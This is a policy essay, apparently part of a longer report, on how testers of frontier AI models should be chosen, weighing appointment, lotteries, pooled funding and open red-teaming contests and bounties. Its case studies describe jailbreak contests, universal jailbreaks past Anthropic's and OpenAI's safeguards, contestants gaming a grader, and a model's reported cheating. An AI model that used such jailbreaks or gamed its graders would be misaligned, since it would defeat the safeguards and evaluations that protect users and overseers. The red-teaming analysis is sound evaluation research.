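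An authority that lacks staff can appoint outsiders or approve the company's choice, both of which need fewer officials. The AI Office has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate to advise it on testing models and other matters, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Uuk proposed letting people move directly from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, with stricter rules afterwards. This would bring in badly needed skills, but for two years some evaluators might be judging models they had helped to build.

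Politicians can also interfere with public testers. In 2026, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was reportedly about to become director of CAISI. The Commerce Department changed its mind while Burns was already going through the hiring process, and reportedly chose Chris Fall, a former government science official. After the European Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Such pressure from abroad might make the Commission hesitate to send harsh evaluators into OpenAI.

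But developers also face political pressure when they choose the testers. The White House made its request about the British institute to the companies, which had to decide whether to share their models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the White House was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A law with published criteria and a right of access would at least make interference more visible. If several countries could test the same model, one government would also find it harder to hide a bad result.

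Another worry is that governments care mostly about national security. Both the British and American institutes removed the word "safety" from their names in 2025, and the White House framework concerns hacking. A security agency may have excellent bioweapons experts but nobody who would notice a chatbot encouraging a lonely user to stop taking medication.

The emphasis on security is a political choice, and other governments have chosen differently. The most serious risks that the AI Act covers include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A country could also let its health regulator appoint testers for medical advice and its security agency appoint testers for hacking. That would cover more kinds of harm, though developers would have to deal with more officials and give each of them access to the model.

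Finally, the industry may capture the authority, so that officials start to see the companies' interests as their own. The nuclear case illustrates this risk. In AI, evaluators and developers also compete to hire from the same small group of experts. An expert who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason to judge its model leniently today, whoever appointed them. For this reason, Uuk wanted a 12-month ban on taking such jobs, but the final European rules don't include one.

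Capture takes time, though, and there are ways to make it harder. The Commission already considers how often it has appointed an expert before, which could stop a few favourites from getting all the work. It could also draw names at random from its standing list. A developer that chooses its own testers already controls the choice, so an authority would have to become very close to the industry before its choices were less independent than the developer's. The larger danger is that the public would trust a captured authority more than it trusts a company, and would look less carefully at its reports.

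## The case for choosing by lottery from a qualified pool

Drawing names at random from a list of qualified testers would stop both officials and developers from favouring particular ones. The argument for such a lottery runs as follows:

- A tester who hopes to work for the same company again has a reason to please it.
- Under a random draw, this report has no effect on who gets the next job.
- Testers chosen by lot will therefore report more truthfully.

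Suppose a developer renews its testing firm's contract 90% of the time after a mild report but only 50% of the time after a harsh one, and the next contract is worth $1 million. The firm can then expect $900,000 in future work after a mild report and $500,000 after a harsh one, so a harsh report costs the firm $400,000. If a lottery among eight firms decides who gets the next contract instead, the firm has a one-in-eight chance whatever it writes, so its expected future work is $125,000 after either report.

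These numbers are invented, and the real penalty for a harsh report may be much smaller. For example, OpenAI chose METR as an embedded assessor five months after METR reported record levels of cheating by one of OpenAI's models. The calculation also assumes that the developer has no other way to reward the firm. If the developer buys $400,000 of security advice from the firm and would cancel the order after a harsh report, such a report again costs the firm the full amount.

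Choosing its own testers can help a company even when every tester is honest. Eight teams would write eight different reports, and a company could hire several teams and publicise the mildest report. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. Meta privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4, and simulations suggest that trying 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points. Meta was choosing among models, but a company that chooses among testers' reports gains in the same way. A company assigned one tester by lottery would have only one report to publish.

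### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants hire and pay the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

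The old system had strict rules for auditors, who had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

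The new system changed four things:

- The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again.
- In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks.

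Late in the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Re-checks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Plants under the new system also polluted less, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

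Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them by lottery. This suggests that the new system changed how auditors behaved and didn't merely replace bad auditors with good ones.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the lottery, because Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately and introduced them all as a package. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant that still chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, even if a fund pays the fee. An auditor picked by lottery may still invent measurements if the fee doesn't cover the work of taking them. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so that pay probably had an effect of its own.

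The experiment is good evidence that testers can become more honest when someone changes who chooses, pays and checks them, but some findings about AI are harder to check than emissions readings. A second laboratory can measure a chimney's emissions ten days later and expect a similar number. A second red team can rerun a jailbreak a hundred times, but it may still disagree with the first about whether a reply would harm a suicidal teenager. The auditors also measured a fixed list of pollutants, so the results are relevant to softened findings but provide little evidence about whether testers drawn by lot would look for more kinds of harm.

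### Municipal auditors in Italy

Italy introduced a lottery without changing as much else. Every Italian municipality has at least one outside auditor, who checks and advises on its budget for a three-year term. The municipal council used to elect the auditor, and the mayor's majority decided the vote. A law of August 2011 replaced the vote with a draw. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's term ran out, between December 2012 and 2015.

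A computer at the local office of the Interior Ministry draws three names for each auditor's post. The council must appoint the first, or the second if the first refuses or is ineligible. Auditors in larger municipalities need more experience. A town with fewer than 5,000 people can get anyone who has been a certified accountant for two years, while one with more than 15,000 needs someone who has been certified for ten years and has had at least two earlier municipal appointments.

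Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used the budgets of 5,603 municipalities to compare those that had switched to choosing auditors by lottery with those still waiting to switch. The lottery broke many personal ties. The share of auditors who got a second term fell from 57% to about 1%, and the share who lived in the municipality they audited fell from almost a third to about 1%.

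After the switch, municipalities' budget surpluses rose by about 8%, or €16 per resident, and so did their debt repayments. Property tax revenue rose by more than 20%, apparently because mayors pursued tax evaders. National rules already kept auditors' fees within narrow limits, and the reform brought no pooled fund and no re-checks, so these results isolate the effect of a lottery better than Gujarat's do. However, the reform also opened the job to newcomers, who made up about 60% of the new list.

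Under the old rules, an auditor in a first term could hope for a second, while an auditor in a second term had nothing more to gain from the mayor. The reform had a larger effect where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term. Vannutelli treats this as suggestive, but we would expect it if the hope of reappointment had been making auditors lenient.

Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) reached a different result from the same reform. In *Auditors’ Conflict of Interest*, they found that surpluses fell after the switch and signs of financial distress increased. They think the drawn auditors were reporting problems that their predecessors had hidden, in which case the worse budgets would reflect more truthful audits. To test this, they used Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in naturally occurring figures. After the reform, the accounts showed fewer signs of invented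 figures in central and southern Italy, but not in the country as a whole.

Vannutelli thinks the two studies disagree mainly because Barone and colleagues included regions with special autonomy, where the reform did not apply. But both studies conclude that the lottery worked, though one found that surpluses rose and the other that they fell. If a rise shows discipline and a fall shows honesty, the surplus can't settle whether the lottery worked. The first-term result and the Benford test are more informative. Together they make it fairly likely that the lottery changed how auditors behaved, but leave more doubt about how truthful their reports became.

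Italy also shows that a government can run such a lottery across thousands of municipalities, with a simple rule for refusals. Keeping the lottery may be harder, since large municipalities won back the power to choose the head of their audit committee in December 2019.

### Drawing the tester or the company

A lottery can also decide whom to test. *Consequences of an Anti-Corruption Experiment for Local Government Performance in Brazil* examines a programme, begun in 2003, in which Brazil's federal government chose municipalities at random for audits by government auditors. Random selection can extend the effect of a small staff, because any municipality might be next, but it does not correct for an auditor who wants to please.

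Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an authority could test all of them without a lottery. It might still use one to choose which of a company's many updates or safety claims to check. The Gujarat experiment used one lottery to assign auditors and another to choose which of their readings to measure again.

### Proposals for AI

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for drawing AI testers by lot. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) comes closest. Licensed evaluators would submit plans for a job, and a committee would reject those that were technically inadequate or insecure. It would then distribute jobs among the remaining evaluators by "transparent rotation or competitive selection". The AI company could object to a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but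 couldn't choose a replacement.

Rotation is like a lottery in that a harsh report doesn't affect when a firm's next turn comes. But rotation is more predictable, so a developer might be able to time a release to get a tester it likes. Under competitive selection, firms still have to please the selection committee instead of the developer.

Other proposals would take the choice away from developers without using a lottery. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes benefits of having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or having a central fund pay the auditor. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to a group of auditors the developer has not selected.

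AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the leading American legislative proposals, including a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to want accurate assessments.

### Paying from a pool

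A developer that pays its tester directly could delay payment or dispute the bill, even if a lottery chose the tester. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* therefore proposes that the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund.

*Key Institutional Considerations* describes how a compulsory fund could work. A law would require companies to pay in advance, with fees based on their size and the complexity of the work. The fund would pay evaluators as they reached agreed milestones, such as handing over their evidence, and wouldn't pay more for a favourable report or for finding more failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

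Suppose six developers each paid $5 million a year into a fund, and the fund paid $1 million for a test of one model. A developer that disliked the report couldn't withhold the fee. But if membership were voluntary, it could leave the following year, and the fund would lose a sixth of its income. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has a similar weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta for further money.

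Anthropic favours pooled or government money. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to direct payment, such as industry levies or payment by insurers, but recommends none of them because there is so little evidence on how well they work. Even with pooled money, a firm with a reputation for leniency will get more work if developers can still decide which firms the fund pays.

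### A lottery for one release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in October and informs the body that runs the lottery in June. The procedure could go like this:

1. **Register.** Testing firms have already applied to join a list. The body has checked their skills, their security and whether they can isolate a test network. Staff who may need classified information already have security clearances. A developer's complaint about a harsh report can't remove a firm from the list.
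2. **Conflict checks.** The list has eight biology firms. One sells the developer other services, and the head of another owns shares in it, so six remain.
3. **Separate draws.** The body draws separately for biology, hacking and harm to distressed users. In each field it draws three names in order, as in Italy.
4. **Objections.** The developer has a week to object to the first firm, with evidence of a conflict, a security problem or a lack of competence. The body decides whether to accept the objection, and publishes how many the developer has made.
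5. **Payment.** The pooled fund pays each firm a fixed $1 million for eight weeks' work. The fee has to cover the real cost, or firms may skip tests, as the auditors in Gujarat probably did.
6. **Re-checks.** A university or government laboratory repeats a random fifth of the tests. A firm whose results repeatedly turn out to be wrong loses its place on the list.

The re-checks matter because, under a lottery, a firm has the same chance of future work whether its report is lazy or harsh. In the rehiring calculation, the firm can expect $125,000 in future work even if it barely tests the model. *Key Institutional Considerations* would let the quality of a firm's past work influence its future assignments. That would give firms a reason to work hard, but also a reason to please whoever judged the quality.

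Whoever writes the entry requirements also has a lot of power. A rule that firms must have tested unreleased frontier models, for instance, would limit the draw to firms that developers had already picked. In Italy's small municipalities, where newcomers could serve, almost all of the improvement came from places that drew a newcomer. An AI lottery could let new firms test minor updates first and qualify for major releases later.

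### Too few firms

OpenAI and Anthropic have named only seven private organisations that test their models, and several of these specialise. A lottery to choose a biology tester might have two candidates, and a conflict-of-interest check could remove one.

Vannutelli recommends combining random assignment with a large pool. Even with only two firms, a lottery removes the incentive to write a favorable report to get rehired, since each firm has a one-in-two chance of the next job whatever it writes. But a firm that expects to work with the same developer at every second release has other reasons to stay on good terms, such as getting quick answers from its engineers. After the Enron scandal, the United States capped how long auditors could serve a client, but Vannutelli says this had limited success because a few large firms dominate the market.

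A lottery could also make it hard for small firms to survive. With eight firms and four $1 million jobs a year, a firm would earn $500,000 a year on average. But if every draw included all eight, a firm would have a 59% chance of getting no work in a given year, so it couldn't easily keep a virologist on salary. The fund could pay each firm a retainer. Or it could give every firm one job before any firm got a second, though the last few draws would then become predictable.

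Guaranteed fees might also attract new firms. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use, and thousands of accountants who had never audited a municipality joined Italy's list. But an accountant can begin auditing a town with fairly little extra training, while a firm that wants to test models for bioweapons risk needs scientists, secure computers and people who understand the models.

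### Matching skills to models

A lottery may assign a team that is good at tricking chatbots to test an agent that controls a computer. Separate draws for each field would help, but they could still pick a firm that meets the minimum standard and is much worse than the best one available.

In a newer summary of the Italian study, Vannutelli reports that the reform worked best where auditors had been most at risk of capture, but also that its effects grew with the auditors' expertise. This suggests a trade-off between independence and expertise.

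One compromise is to ask firms for test plans, reject the inadequate ones and pick one of the rest by lottery. If five out of eight plans are good enough, the best plan has a one-in-five chance of winning. That may be acceptable when any competent team would probably find the important problems. A lottery makes less sense when only one firm has the right technique, for instance for studying what happens inside a model. A public authority could then appoint that firm directly.

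### Losing familiarity with the system

A firm drawn by lot may not know the developer's tools and staff, which is a serious handicap if it has only two or three days. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that even private auditors appointed by a public body may get less access than officials would, and that appointing them may cause delays.

One possible solution, modeled on Italy's three-year terms, is to draw a team once and have it test all of a developer's releases for three years. The team would have no hope of extending its contract by writing a mild report. It would have time to learn the system, but also to become friendly with the developer's staff. In Italy, the improvement in budgets stayed roughly constant over the three years, so there was no obvious sign that auditors became more lenient as they got to know the mayor.

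The Italian reform also had a larger effect where the new auditor lived at least an hour away, which suggests that outsiders can do well. But one town's accounts look much like another's. AI developers' systems differ more and change faster, so an outsider would probably need more help from the developer.

### Collusion in a small pool

If only a few firms are on the list, they can influence who gets a job by refusing it. If the developer's favourite comes third in the draw, for example, the first two firms could turn the job down as a favour to the developer or to the third firm. In Italy, about 20% of the municipal auditors drawn first refused, but the best predictor of a refusal was distance from home, and refusals were unrelated to the municipality's financial health. An AI lottery could publish every refusal and bar any firm that refuses without a good reason from the next draw.

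Firms might also go easy on one another's work, so the re-checks in the example go to a university or government laboratory and not to another firm on the list. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks weren't competing with the auditors they checked, because they were not allowed to audit the plants in the experiment.

A developer could also try to win over the whole pool, for example by giving every firm a small consulting contract. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* notes that an auditor appointed by a public body can still have a conflict of interest if it sells other services to the company it audits. *Outsider Oversight* suggests that an oversight board could ban such sales.

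A ban would be easy for METR to follow, since it takes no money from AI companies, but much harder for Irregular, which works for several of them. If the rules forced firms like Irregular to choose between the lottery and their existing customers, some would probably keep their customers, and the pool would shrink further.

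## The case for open calls

Supporters of open calls argue that nobody knows in advance who will break a model, so the organiser should let anyone try and judge people by what they find. A lottery can only draw firms that are on its list, and the person who would have found a flaw may not be on it. Companies and officials who pick testers can miss that person too.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin, but only when the user mixes Tagalog and English. A nurse in Manila might notice this within an hour. A developer would probably never think of inviting her, and she couldn't join a lottery for testing firms.

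Open calls take four main forms:

- A public event lets people attack a model at a set time and place, often for an hour or less.
- A prize competition runs online for days or weeks and pays for successful attacks.
- A bug bounty pays people who report flaws. For dangerous subjects such as biology, AI developers vet people before letting them take part.
- A safe harbour protects researchers who test a model on their own initiative. The developer promises not to sue them or close their accounts if they follow certain rules.

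### Bug bounties in software

Software companies were paying strangers to find security flaws long before AI companies did. The programmer Eric Raymond summed up the idea as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people look, any given bug will be easy for somebody to spot. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined this using data on 35 public bounty programmes from HackerOne, a website that connects organisations with security researchers.

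Programmes with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bug discoveries. But each researcher tended to find a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory about software testing. Each researcher finds the bugs that their particular skills and habits of thought reveal, then struggles to find more. Somebody with a different background may see other bugs straight away.

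Bugs found later earned higher rewards on average, but the chance of finding another one in the same programme fell faster than the rewards rose. Researchers therefore had a reason to move on to new programmes. Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch. The study's fitted curve implies that a programme would get about a fifth as many discoveries per week after a year as in its first week.

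Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new researchers rather than working harder to keep those who have already done well. They warn that private programmes, which select their participants, shrink the pool of researchers. OpenAI did roughly the opposite when it tested ChatGPT Agent with 16 biologists who had all worked on its earlier campaigns.

The study does not prove that newcomers are better. Programmes with many easy bugs may simply attract more researchers, and Maillart and colleagues did not compare newcomers and veterans on the same software. AI models also differ from ordinary software, where a company can usually fix a bug for good. A weakness in a model may come back in a slightly different form, so an experienced attacker may keep finding problems for longer.

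### DEF CON

An early public test of chatbots took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. The models are now long out of date, but the event showed how an organiser could let thousands of people attack them. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* names the organisers as SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence. The participants included 220 community college students and people from other organisations that tend to get new technology late.

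Contestants had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 tasks of varying difficulty, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Seven judges scored their submissions, and the prize was a graphics card. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 2,244 users and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. The users submitted 6,384 attacks, and the judges accepted 2,702, or about 42%.

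The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) called the event a prototype for later ones. The event showed that ordinary people could make leading chatbots misbehave. But an accepted submission meant only that someone had completed a task on the organisers' list, and the companies may already have known about the problem.

The 2024 event addressed this weakness. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that the organisers asked for flaws missing from the model card, a short document describing what a model is supposed to do. This made better use of a crowd, because contestants had to find something the document left out.

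### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan ran a much larger contest online from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. The targets were AI agents built on 22 models from eight companies, including some unreleased models. The agents worked with simulated tools, so an agent that made a forbidden payment spent no real money.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, an average of roughly 900 each. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of misbehaviour the contest covered. The prizes came to $171,800, less than $3 per successful attempt.

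The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. The institute and its American counterpart coordinated the judging. AI systems made the initial decisions, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't have gone easy on a company they hoped to work for.

The contest also allowed comparisons that a developer's own testers can't make. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too. Gray Swan and its partners made a benchmark from 4,700 of the attacks and found that these also worked on two models outside the contest. Competitors would have learned much less about their own models from one company's campaign.

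### Anthropic's invited testers and the public

Anthropic held two rounds of tests on its constitutional classifiers, which are AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous content. For the first round, a bug bounty run through HackerOne, it chose participants for their experience, available time and ethical judgment. It opened the second, in February 2025, to the public. The table combines figures from the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) and Anthropic's post of the same name (2025), which covers both rounds.

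| | Invited testers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People | 800 applied, 405 received invitations, 183 were active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | About 4,700 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

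Four participants in the public round answered all eight questions, all in the last two of its seven days. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and decided afterwards to pay all four.

It would be easy to conclude that the public found what the invited testers had missed. But the two rounds differed in too many ways for a clean comparison:

- The invited testers attacked a prototype so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. By the time of the public round, Anthropic had developed a version that refused far fewer harmless requests.
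- For most of the first round, testers could submit a set of answers, learn which ones had passed, and try once more. The public had an automated grader that gave much quicker feedback.
- The questions were different, and some may have been easier. In the first round, the easiest question fell in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four.
- Anthropic published its account of the first round when the public round began, so newcomers could learn from earlier attempts.

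Anthropic named the winners but did not say whether any had taken part in the first round. A fair test would have randomly assigned invited and uninvited people to attack the same system under the same rules.

The invited testers found one problem that Anthropic wasn't looking for. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it turned out that Anthropic had installed the filter incorrectly, which let some text through after the filter had flagged it. This supports the argument for having many people attack a system, though the finding came from a selected group.

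### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's biology bounties are much less open. The *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT Agent, and the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) opened for applications about five weeks later. Both offered $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer ten dangerous questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that worked on five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that this would become an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000.

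OpenAI invites some people from a list of biology red teamers it already trusts. Others can apply by giving their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI decides whom to accept. Everyone who joins signs a non-disclosure agreement. Under the April terms, the agreement covers their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications.

This is similar to OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, except that OpenAI pays for success instead of time. In its announcements, OpenAI asks about experience but doesn't say how much is enough, so applicants can't tell in advance whether they will be accepted. This is closer to choosing testers and offering them a prize than to issuing a call that anyone who meets published conditions can answer.

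The secrecy also makes the results hard to interpret. OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement how many people it had admitted or whether anyone had won. If nobody claims the $50,000, that may be because the safeguards are excellent or because OpenAI admitted only a few people. A winner would need OpenAI's permission to tell the public. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly reported that strangers had beaten its filters.

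### Testing without an invitation

Some researchers want to study problems that no contest covers. They can open an ordinary account and start testing, but the company may mistake them for criminals and close it. For example, a psychologist might plan to spend three months posing as teenagers with eating disorders to see how a chatbot responds. If the company closed the account in week five, the study would end there.

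*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that such fears, and the fear of legal action, discourage good-faith research. They ask the major developers to promise both legal and technical protection. A legal promise alone wouldn't help the psychologist, because an automated system could still close the account.

Some companies already run researcher access programmes. Longpre and colleagues consider these an inadequate substitute for a safe harbour because they represent few communities, provide too little money and aren't independent of the companies' interests. A safe harbour lets researchers choose a subject without asking the developer whether it is worth studying.

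AI companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. They must publish the criteria they use to judge applications. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the findings.

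In return, evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting flaws, which normally can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible in exceptional cases, for example if publishing would make a serious risk worse.

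This is a much stronger right to publish than OpenAI's bounty offers. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators who have applied for access, so it may not protect a researcher the company had turned down. This part of the code covers only advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company may skip the special access if it can show that its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

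Under the code's separate rule for testing before release, companies must use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is comparably safe or they can't find any "after reasonable efforts", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The code mentions public calls for evaluators, and a company that had published one could more easily show that it had made such efforts. Without a public call, a company might ask three firms it knows, find them all busy, and release the model without outside evaluation.

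The value of an open call depends largely on who counts as qualified. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the AI Office planned to choose the experts for its workshop on this question by their experience in evaluating advanced models, their record in AI governance, or both. The nurse in Manila would be unlikely to get a place. The chosen experts know what good testing requires, but they may write requirements that suit people like themselves.

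### The organiser still sets the target

An open call lets more people look for flaws, but the organiser decides which flaws earn a prize. Gray Swan and its partners wrote the 44 scenarios in their contest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding software. A contestant who found that a model under test encouraged lonely users to stop seeing their friends would have won nothing in either programme.

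The definition of success can also be too narrow. Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic's challenge required a single jailbreak that worked on every question. An attack that worked on only some of them could still have revealed a worrying gap. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because somebody without scientific training would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. That is a good reason to offer the largest prize for a universal jailbreak, but not to ignore less general ones. In the first round, Anthropic did pay for partial success.

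Contestants also adapt to the scoring. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best-scoring reports in the first round had exploited the grading system, which proved weaker than the filter. The contestants got the model to produce answers that earned points but were probably much less useful to an attacker than their scores indicated.

An organiser could reserve part of the prize money for harms that nobody had listed, as the 2024 DEF CON event did for flaws missing from the model card. Judging these would be slower and more subjective than judging listed harms. Groups other than the developer could also run contests. A health charity, for example, could hold one on the medical advice given by any public chatbot. The charity would need the kind of safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose, because without it the developer could ban the contestants.

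### Who enters, and who gets paid

Contestants select themselves, and they are unlikely to resemble the people who use the model. Contests attract people who hear about them, enjoy breaking things and can afford to work unpaid. Only four of the 339 people in Anthropic's public round received any money. The invited testers earned about $20 an hour on average, if Anthropic's estimate of their time is right, but individual earnings varied widely because the company paid mainly for successful reports.

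A security enthusiast may be happy to spend a weekend working for the chance of a prize, while a child psychiatrist with a full clinic probably won't. Prizes therefore suit people who already have the time and technical skill, even when anyone can enter. The organisers of the 2023 event at DEF CON dealt with this partly by bringing in students and community groups. Other organisers could pay people for their time, translate the instructions, or hold events in hospitals and schools.

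The people who answer an open call can find problems that invited experts missed, even if they are a biased group, as long as their biases differ from the developer's. But a contest with 2,000 entrants may cover fewer kinds of harm than a panel of 20 carefully chosen people if all the entrants are security researchers.

### Easy wins and slow work

If each contestant at DEF CON in 2023 took one 50-minute turn, they spent fewer than 1,900 hours in total testing the models. Anthropic's 183 invited testers spent more than twice as long in total, and they could return to the same problem day after day, which matters because some flaws take much longer than 50 minutes to find.

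*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes later bounty tests of Anthropic's filters. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in an older version and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. In a stronger version they found only one, which took 100 hours.

Bounty testers sent about 569,000 queries to another, cheaper version of the system without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red teamers outside the bounty did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have made the system seem safer than it was, so an unclaimed prize is weak evidence of safety, even when many people have tried to win it.

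The prize rules can make the problem worse. Gray Swan rewarded contestants for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being the first to break a model. These rules helped it collect 62,000 successful attacks in a month. But a contestant who spends three weeks on one difficult flaw may earn less than someone who repeats an easy one across many models. Larger prizes for rare or severe flaws would help, and so would paying a few people a salary so they don't need to win.

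### When a finding is dangerous

An open contest teaches many strangers how to attack a model, and some may keep the best attacks secret or sell them. Maillart and colleagues worry about this in ordinary software, and recommend making it quick and easy to report a bug and get paid. A terrorist group might offer more than $50,000 for a reliable way to get help with a biological weapon, but most researchers presumably wouldn't want to sell to one.

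Organisers can reduce the danger while keeping the contest open. Anthropic gave its invited testers questions whose answers would not themselves be hazardous. Gray Swan used simulated tools, so a successful attack did no damage, and planned to keep its benchmark's leaderboard private to prevent misuse. However, a filter may treat stand-in questions differently from the questions a real attacker would ask.

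In Gray Swan's contest, attacks that worked on one company's model often worked on others. If a tester finds such an attack in OpenAI's bounty and can tell only OpenAI, users of other companies' models may remain exposed. Confidentiality can protect people while a developer fixes a flaw, but an agreement could let the tester report the attack privately to every affected developer and publish a general description after the developers fix it.

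### Access for a few, a product for everyone

Some tests need access that an open call can't give everyone. Thousands of strangers with a helpful-only model could do real harm, and few companies would let them read an unreleased model's reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute special configurations of its safeguards to test. The institute reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's monitoring systems. A member of the public who attacked the same systems might have their account closed without learning anything else.

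Open contests can include unreleased models, as Gray Swan's did. But its contestants could only interact with the agents through a website, so they couldn't retrain the models, inspect their inner workings or read the records of how their developers used them. An outsider needs more access than that to find out whether training has taught a model to deceive people.

The European code lets companies set different numbers and entry criteria for different kinds of access. A company could let 500 researchers test its public model without limits on use, let 50 of them read the model's reasoning, and give 10 a version with few safeguards. For deeper access, the company would have to check researchers' skills and security more thoroughly, and the call would be less open.

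Developers could use contests to help fill the smaller groups. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a public model has shown their skill better than a CV can, and might deserve a closer look at the next model. Uber similarly used its bug bounty to identify security researchers it might hire. Maillart and colleagues warn that this could discourage people who don't expect to get a job, so that fewer take part. A developer that promotes its best contestants would still need to keep the contest attractive to everyone else.

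## Whether the choice of testers narrows the threats covered

Every way of choosing testers leaves some people out. OpenAI discussed this in the GPT-4 system card, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and chose them for their research or experience in particular areas of risk. As a result, the testers tended to have a lot of higher education or industry experience, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain. OpenAI thought its selection had probably affected how they interpreted some risks and how they probed the model's politics, values and default behaviour.

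This admission is fairly credible because OpenAI had little to gain from it, but it was a judgement about what had probably happened. To find out what the testers had missed, OpenAI would have had to give the same model and brief to a second team with different backgrounds. Few researchers have run a comparison like that, though several have run similar ones.

### Some testers find much more than others

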